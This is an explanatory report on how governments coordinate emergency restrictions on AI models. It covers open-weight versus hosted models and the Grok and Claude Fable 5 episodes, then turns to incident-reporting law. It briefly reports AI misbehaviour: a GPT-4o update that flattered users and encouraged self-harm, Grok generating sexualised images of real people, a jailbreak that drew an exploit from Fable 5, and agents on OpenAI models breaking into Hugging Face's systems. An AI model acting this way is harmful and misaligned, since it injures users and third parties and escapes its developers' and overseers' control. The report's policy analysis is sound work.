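# Coordinating emergency action on an AI model across many countries

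## What does it mean to stop an AI model in many countries at once?

Coordinated emergency action on an AI model means that regulators in several countries act to restrict or end its use at about the same time, before anyone has finished a full investigation of it. Coordination is needed because a company can release a new model in almost every country on the same day, while the power to restrict it lies with separate governments, each with its own laws and pace. Officials have dealt with similar problems involving contaminated food, faulty aircraft and epidemics, but they have only a handful of cases involving AI models to learn from.

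An emergency measure is an urgent order or agreed step that limits or ends the use of a model while the facts are still uncertain. Most of the models at issue are general-purpose AI models. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The same model may help children with homework and search a hospital's records, so an order against it affects both uses at once.

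### Hosted and open-weight models

How far anyone can stop a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

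Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open-weight releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still delete the copies they offer. This is a real obstacle for casual users, though a determined person can find a copy stored elsewhere.

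Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

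Countries also differ in their legal power over the developer. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer directly, usually because the developer has its headquarters there. A host state is a country where people use the model but the developer has no such base. A host state can normally control only the service within its own borders, though it may also put pressure on the developer through fines or access to its market. A home state may be able to shut down a hosted model everywhere with a single directive. In June 2026, a US directive against foreign access led Anthropic to disable its Claude Fable 5 for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

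### From a warning to a recall

A regulator that suspects a hazard can take milder steps than a ban. It can warn users or press the developer to add a safeguard, such as a filter against a particular jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to block). It can also restrict the model to certain customers or have the developer switch off a single function, such as image editing.

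Withdrawal and recall are the most severe steps. Withdrawal stops further supply of a model or product on a market, and recall takes back or disables what users already have. The AI Act makes this distinction for AI systems, meaning the finished products, and *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, uses the same two terms for the general-purpose models those products are built on.

The distinction between withdrawing a product and recalling it comes from physical goods, and it applies to some AI models better than others. For a hosted model, the two steps are nearly the same, because every answer comes from the developer's computers and cutting off the service affects new and existing users alike. Download sites can withdraw an open-weight model, but nobody can recall copies from people who don't want to give them up. Regulators can still order law-abiding companies to stop using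 their copies, but they have to find those companies country by country. Quick joint action on an open-weight model is therefore most useful in the hours before copies spread, and much less useful afterwards.

### Learning, deciding and carrying out

Any joint emergency response involves three jobs: learning of the hazard, deciding what to do about it, and carrying out the decision. These jobs often fall to different people. A developer's security staff may notice the misuse, a minister may decide on the response, and engineers at a cloud company may have to implement it. Doing one job well does little to make up for failure in another. For example, a regulator's ability to decide within an hour is of little use if news of the hazard takes a month to reach it.

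Part of learning of a hazard is deciding whether to escalate it, which means passing it from national handling to international coordination. Most incidents do not warrant the attention of many governments. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a test for this decision with three outcomes: escalate, when the response requires international coordination; alert, when sharing information or lending help is enough; and discard. Under the test, some events escalate at once, before any proof of harm, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model. Others escalate only if the harm is severe and containing it requires several countries. When the team applied the test to ten incidents, the result was escalate for five, alert for two and discard for three. The team chose the incidents to cover the gravest kinds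 of risk, so the true share that needs joint action is probably well below half.

Governments can organise the jobs in four main ways.

A notification duty requires a developer or national regulator to tell a named authority about an incident or hazard within a set time. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border disease. Alerts under the treaty are compulsory and must be sent within a set time, which gives every country the same information while the facts are still unclear. Each country still decides for itself how to respond.

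Under mutual recognition, one authority investigates and acts, and the others apply its measure without investigating again themselves. Any member can start the process, so the group can move as fast as its quickest regulator, but one regulator's overreaction can also take effect across the whole group.

Under a lead authority arrangement, the member countries agree beforehand which national regulator decides, or decides first, on behalf of the rest. The developer answers to one office instead of ten, but all ten countries then depend on how well staffed that office is and how willing it is to confront a company that may be a large local employer.

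A central authority decides for all the national ones. The European Commission has this role for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its authority covers only the EU market, so it cannot decide for regulators elsewhere.

Where governments have none of these, officials rely on personal contacts. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says the response was fast partly because of informal exchanges between companies and public agencies. The episode led to very few lasting international arrangements, which the institute attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction.

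### Why the slowest country matters

If nine out of ten countries block a hosted model, people in those nine can often still reach it by routing their connection through the tenth. Someone in the tenth can also use it to defraud or attack people anywhere. The developer has a commercial reason to keep serving the tenth country, and may move staff or servers there if the others keep the block in place. In 2026, governments objected to sexualised deepfakes from Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that xAI then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal.

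The country that acts first loses the model's benefits immediately, and its firms must compete with foreign rivals that still have the tool. It gains less safety than it hoped because harm keeps arriving from abroad, and part of the gain goes to countries that did nothing. Mengesha describes the general problem as diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, which encourages everyone to wait for somebody else to act. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty makes this worse. When players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, joint investment collapses even among people who would prefer to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will. Mengesha writes mainly about the safety policies of AI companies, but regulators dealing with a model they only partly understand are in much the same position.

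The case for simultaneous action is strongest when a danger crosses borders and neither the developer nor the home state will end it quickly. Many hazards do not require it. If one hospital has installed a model badly, or a chatbot gives voters in one country the wrong polling date, the local regulator can deal with it. If the developer of a hosted model is able and willing to fix the fault, as OpenAI was with GPT-4o, other governments need only know that it has been fixed. If the home state has already stopped a hosted model everywhere, the host states have no action left to coordinate.

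### Ten regulators with an average delay of five days

Countries can act at very different times even if nobody is negligent. Suppose ten regulators receive the same evidence on the same day. Each works alone and takes 5 days on average to act, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. A regulator that has not yet acted then has about an 18 per cent chance of acting in the next 24 hours, however long it has already taken.

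While all ten are still undecided, the average wait until one of them acts is 5/10, or half a day. Nine remain, and the next wait averages 5/9 of a day. The waits lengthen as the group shrinks, and the last regulator takes a further 5 days by itself. The average time until all ten have acted is the sum:

5 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 14.6 days

The model stays available somewhere for about two weeks after the first country acts, although the typical regulator needs only five days. Waiting for the last two regulators takes up half of the total time. With more countries, the first acts sooner and the last acts later. With 27, the number of EU member states, the first acts after four and a half hours on average and the last after 19.5 days.

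Making the first regulator's decision binding in every country would stop a model sooner than doubling every regulator's speed. If all ten regulators worked twice as fast, the last would still take 7.3 days to act. If the first decision instead bound all ten countries, and the other regulators had one day to put it into effect, the model would be unavailable in all ten after about 1.5 days. Total exposure, counted as the days the model is available in each country added together, would fall from 50 country-days to at most 14.

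These figures depend on generous assumptions. Real regulators follow the same news and imitate each other, which narrows the gap between the average regulator and the last. Some hear late, lack the legal power to act or do not believe in the danger, which widens it, and a single regulator that never acts makes the average time to full coverage infinite. Real delays also do not follow an exponential distribution, since most procedures include steps that take a fixed minimum time. But when delays vary widely and are mostly independent, the last of many regulators will act long after the average one.

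### One mistake in every country

The calculation took for granted that the model was dangerous. Suppose instead that it is safe enough to keep, and that each of the ten regulators has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If they act alone, the chance that all ten ban it is practically nil, and on average half a country loses it. If the first decision binds everyone, one error is enough, and the chance that at least one of the ten errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. Requiring two or three regulators to reach the same conclusion separately changes the picture:

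| Rule | Average time until the decision covers all ten, if the model is dangerous | Chance that all ten lose the model, if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 14.6 days | practically nil |
| One decision binds all | 0.5 days | 40% |
| Two matching decisions bind all | 1.1 days | 9% |
| Three matching decisions bind all | 1.7 days | 1% |

(The times leave out the extra day for putting the decision into effect.)

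On these numbers a second opinion is worth the delay, since it takes about half a day and removes more than three quarters of the false alarms. But this assumes that the two regulators judge separately. If both rely on the same flawed test report, the second opinion adds almost nothing, and mutual recognition is meant to let the second regulator act without checking for itself.

The 40 per cent is an instance of a more general result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when each of several well-meaning agents can take an initiative alone, on their own judgement, they take it more often than is best for everyone. The agent who most overestimates the initiative's value decides for the rest. This applies both to a ban that any one country can trigger for all and to the release of an open-weight model, where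 one optimistic developer commits the whole world. The three philosophers favour more deference to the group, but *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises this remedy and notes their own concession that the historical record does not support the principle. Requiring wide agreement before any emergency measure would also bring back the delays the rule was meant to cure, since waiting for six of the ten regulators takes 4.2 days on average.

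Withdrawing a model by mistake does damage. Firms lose a tool they have built into their work. After the Fable 5 order, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advised companies to consider spreading their work across several models. Some users will have relied on the model for protection, for instance to find flaws in their software before an attacker does. Over time, false alarms also erode the credibility of warnings and create pressure to relax standards, as Mengesha observes.

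Still, stopping a model by mistake is easier to undo than failing to stop a dangerous one. A developer can switch a hosted model back on, but nobody can reverse a death or retrieve stolen weights. That favours acting early on a serious warning, provided the order is short-lived and lapses unless somebody renews it on better evidence. Chatham House recommends a similar approach to national emergency powers, in which governments define the triggers in advance, and courts and transparency rules limit what follows. Across borders, countries must also agree on who sets the triggers. The institute notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the advanced economies dominated the rule-making, and many countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say in the remedies. A shared trigger for AI models could easily repeat this, since the countries with most of the users are seldom home to the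 developers.

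## What happened when governments acted against Grok and Claude Fable 5?

In January 2026, authorities in Asia, Europe and North America took separate measures over sexualised images people were making with xAI's Grok. In June, the US government issued a single order about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models went offline worldwide the same evening. All were hosted models from American developers, so in both cases the United States was the home state and every other country was a host state.

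### Grok: separate measures in each country

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, which is built into the network, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or wearing even less. Grok posted the results in public replies. Some of the people in the pictures were children.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, examined about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. About 2 per cent, or roughly 400 images, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not all of those were sexual. These figures come from a sample of one week's images, so the total was certainly larger.

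| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report what it has done about the images |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, demands an explanation from X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
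| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says Grok will stop editing real people into revealing clothing |
| Mid-January | The Philippines blocks Grok, then restores it within about a week |
| 23 January | Malaysia ends its block |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal case against X |
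| 1 February | Indonesia ends its block, on condition that X keeps to its promises |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection regulator, which took X to court in 2024 over Grok's training data, opens an inquiry |
| 23 February | 61 data protection authorities issue a joint statement on AI-generated images |

Only the three Asian blocks were emergency measures in the sense used here. Ofcom and the Commission were investigating whether X had met its duties as a platform under their online safety laws, and such cases take months. The Commission could have ordered interim measures when it opened its case but did not. Both investigations were still open when Indonesia ended the last of the blocks.

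The blocks cut off the whole chatbot because of one function, so a student in Jakarta who used Grok for translation lost access to it too. They also did little for Indonesians whose photographs people abroad were editing.

xAI made its changes in stages, and the most important one, on 14 January, had gaps. It applied only where such images were illegal, and reporters could still obtain some from Grok's separate app afterwards. Each government that had blocked Grok then settled its own terms with the company. The joint statement came six weeks after the first block. It told companies what safeguards the authorities expected of image tools, but it bound nobody.

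### Fable 5: a day from warning to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing.

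A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told US officials several times that the launch was coming and that the officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself says that it had explicit approval, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that an Amazon team had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Fortune (2026) reported that the two men spoke the same day. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides cloud services to governments.

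At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear from public accounts whether each company had tested the model itself or had only heard about Amazon's result. If they had only heard about it, their calls gave the government no independent evidence beyond Amazon's warning.

The rest happened on Friday 12 June, in US Eastern time:

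- In the early part of the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model.
- At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details.
- At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- At 9:59 pm, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), whose script was greeting Fable 5 about once a minute, got an error message in place of a reply.

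Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, and that breaches carried financial and civil penalties. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. American citizens could in principle have kept using Fable 5, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

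### A jailbreak that weaker models could match

The evidence was a report by Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in a body of software code. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had since reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, it repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit were able to produce one, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

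Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but several outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the signatories considered Anthropic's models only an incremental advance on rival systems and argued that the ban was slowing fixes for software flaws.

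The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This reported assessment is awkward for the government, which issued its order while the earlier version was in place.

The government still had some reason for caution. Anthropic had written at the launch that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who learned on the third day that somebody had got past those safeguards, even narrowly, could reasonably have wanted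 a pause while specialists looked at the report. The published evidence supports a pause of a few days much better than one of more than two weeks.

Anthropic objected to both the threshold for a recall and the procedure. It argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to justify a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

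### Using export law to stop a hosted model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for something. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

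The government had apparently never before used export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It was far from clear that the controls applied, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights or the code. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over such access.

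Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. The government could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because the export regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as a release of technology, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct its source code.

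The order's scope was also a problem. The military-intelligence rule lists a limited set of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Any foreign regulator that had copied the American measure would have been relying on an order that a court might cancel.

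The order also needed approval from few agencies. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review saved time, but it also left out the State Department, the agency most likely to ask what America's allies would think. S&P Global (2026) reported that the committee pressed Kessler on Amazon's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, adding that the government had evaluated the risk itself and that such assessments were CAISI's job.

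### Conflicting explanations of what would end it

Officials gave different accounts of what had to happen before the models could return. On the Friday, one told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On the Saturday, the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the government wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. On the Sunday, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

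Anthropic controlled only the patch. Hardening government networks was the government's job, and it is not obvious what would resolve a complaint about a company's attitude.

The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. The administration says Anthropic heard about the problem and dismissed it as an isolated finding, while Anthropic says officials demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes and would not say why. Both accounts may be partly true. By the evening, Anthropic had seen a demonstration and judged it trivial, and officials quite possibly mistook this judgement for a lack of seriousness.

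### Eighteen days offline

Talks began at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline even for Americans. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic knew exactly who was using it.

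The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, after 18 full days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. The company admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and users soon complained about this and about refusals on basic biology, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts.

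Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company presented these as its own proposals, but it made them while the government could still shut off its best product. The Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

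Anthropic drew a further lesson from the episode, which was that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scoring system based on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
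- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these, because a small older model could do the same thing. A shared score could also help foreign regulators, who now have to judge each jailbreak from scratch. But the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge, and in June one of them warned about another.

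The order influenced other developers too. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The government's framework for sharing models before release is officially voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

### What allied governments knew

Allied governments do not appear to have had any warning. None of the accounts of 11 and 12 June mentions a call to a foreign government, and allied governments reacted with surprise in the following days.

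The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That made it an obvious choice for a second opinion on Amazon's report, but nothing suggests that the US government asked for one. British hospitals, banks and researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it overnight. The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption. The Next Web, citing *The Telegraph*, reported that a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one.

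In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the order took that away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 14 June the Commission was still working out what the order meant for European users.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, came closest to suggesting prior contact. He spoke of a "good flow of information" with Washington on AI and said the Americans had identified some risks with the models, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. But he was speaking two days after the shutdown and did not say Canada had known beforehand.

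### Allies objected to their dependence more than to the danger

Few foreign leaders disputed that the models might be dangerous. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the risks of such models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, SecurityWeek reported. The Commission acknowledged serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency steps should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. "It is never a good idea to have one option," Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Gillies and Ma (2026), *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake to keep relying on so few suppliers.

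Other politicians were blunter. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands all amplified calls for European control over AI, despite their political differences. At the G7 summit that week, Macron explored ways for trusted partners to regain access.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". Sharaf was asking for a say in such controls and did not object to them in principle.

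The anger did not stop other cooperation. By the end of June, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure supplies of chips and minerals. But the episode gave several governments a reason to fund alternatives, and the United States cannot switch off a model that an ally has built itself.

### The stronger evidence got the slower response

| | Grok | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
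| Speed | First block 16 days after the images began to spread | Offline worldwide about a day after Amazon's warning |
| Consistency | Three countries blocked it, others investigated, most did neither | The same result in every country |
| Evidence | Thousands of public images | One company's private report |
| Reasons given | Public and broadly similar | A confidential letter, then conflicting explanations |
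| Route back to service | Separate terms with each government | Terms with one government |

Anyone with an X account could see what Grok was doing, and it had already harmed real people. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. Yet Fable 5 went offline everywhere within a day, but Grok never did. Neither the strength of the evidence nor the severity of the harm explains the difference. Fable 5's home state acted against it, whereas only host states blocked Grok.

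Having a single decision-maker also made the return simpler. Fable 5 came back for everyone at once when the US government was satisfied, whereas Grok came back on three different dates in three countries that had objected to the same thing. But nobody could correct the US government if it was wrong. Britain had tested Fable 5 and wanted it back, but this had no effect on the decision.

Publishing the reasons would have helped other countries decide how to respond in June. The Commerce letter became public only on 16 June, when Bloomberg printed it, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A foreign regulator could not tell from it whether to impose a similar measure, ignore the matter or offer help. In contrast, Indonesia's reasons for blocking Grok were public, and Malaysia acted for the same reasons a day later.

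### Was Grok an easy case?

The Grok case was in several ways an easy one for regulators to coordinate on. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, the evidence was public, and one company ran the model and could change it within hours. Even so, the case may not prove that regulators cannot coordinate when conditions are easy.

In other ways it was not. Countries differ on whether making a sexualised image of an adult without consent is a crime, and on whether a bikini counts. Some regulators could block a website, while others could only open a case. In the United States, xAI's home country, California's attorney general investigated and on 16 January demanded that xAI stop, but the federal government issued no order like the one Anthropic received five months later.

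Faster coordination also probably would not have saved much time. If Indonesia's block had immediately bound every other country, Grok would have gone offline worldwide on 10 January, four days before X announced its main restriction. By 10 January, the images had already been spreading for 16 days. Most of the delay came before any government had made a decision that others could have copied, so requiring countries to recognise one another's measures would not have shortened that part. An earlier warning, or a regulator with the power to suspend one function while it investigated, would have saved more time.

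Coordination would have helped more with what followed. X's fix did not reach countries with weaker laws, and the company would have found it hard to refuse a joint demand from many regulators for a worldwide fix. Regulators made no such demand in January, when it would have mattered most. The case is therefore fair evidence that agreement about a harm does not by itself produce a common remedy, but weaker evidence that coordination fails when governments attempt it, because there is little sign that they did.

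### Did the United States act for everyone?

The June order is the best evidence so far that a home state can stop a hosted model in every country. The shutdown took less than five hours from the arrival of the letter and required no action by foreign regulators, which no combination of host states could have matched.

The order's worldwide effect was partly accidental. It barred only foreigners from using Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept the model and everyone else would have lost it, which would have done little to protect other countries from a hacking tool. The next developer to receive such an order may well be able to sort its users.

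IAPP offers a more generous reading, in which the government wanted to make a model safe and used export control because no other legal tool was available. Officials' first request, on the Friday afternoon, supports this, since they asked Anthropic to take both models down completely. The exemption of 26 June fits it less well, because by then the government could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and it chose American organisations. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and the trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

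The order also did not remove the ability that had caused the alarm. Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit, and it remained freely available throughout. A home state can act on behalf of all countries only against its own developers, and Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model.

The greatest weakness of leaving emergencies to the home state is that a host state is protected only from dangers that worry the home state, and only when they worry it. In January, people in many countries wanted the United States to restrain an American company, but the federal government issued no order. In June, it issued an order that covered the whole world, though few if any foreign governments had asked for one. Washington saw a threat to its own security only in the second case.

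Host states could rely less on Washington's judgement if their own experts could examine the models, but this has been slow to happen. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use and which Anthropic had released without the UK institute's usual tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

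## Who must report a dangerous AI incident, to whom and how soon?

The US government heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, and regulators learned of Grok's images from public posts. Neither warning was made under a legal duty to report. Such duties do exist, and they were seriously tested in July 2026, when it emerged that agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. California's emergency office decided that state law did not require a report, and European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act did.

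### What the European Union requires

The AI Act has separate rules for models and finished products. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for ignoring it until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

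Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Some harm must therefore have happened already. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point out that this requirement leaves out near misses. It also leaves out clusters of incidents that are minor individually but serious together.

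Article 73 sets a similar duty for companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, and that authority must inform the Commission. Article 73 does not cover developers that supply only the underlying model.

For models, the Act requires only that reports come "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. The count starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines, and Meta did not sign the code.

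### What American states require

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage.

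A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that counts even if it causes no harm. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Both take effect in January 2027. New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). However, the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition.

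SB 53 also requires developers to tell the police or another suitable authority about imminent threats within 24 hours, according to an analysis written for the California Assembly while the bill was pending. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so on a literal reading it will seldom help before somebody has been hurt.

California requires one kind of report even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

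### China and South Korea

China has the shortest deadlines, though they come from cybersecurity rules rather than a law on AI models. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a sizeable cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. If a model broke into a Chinese company's computers, that company would probably have to report the attack, but the rules probably would not cover a model that gave someone instructions for making a poison. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they find, but set no fixed deadline.

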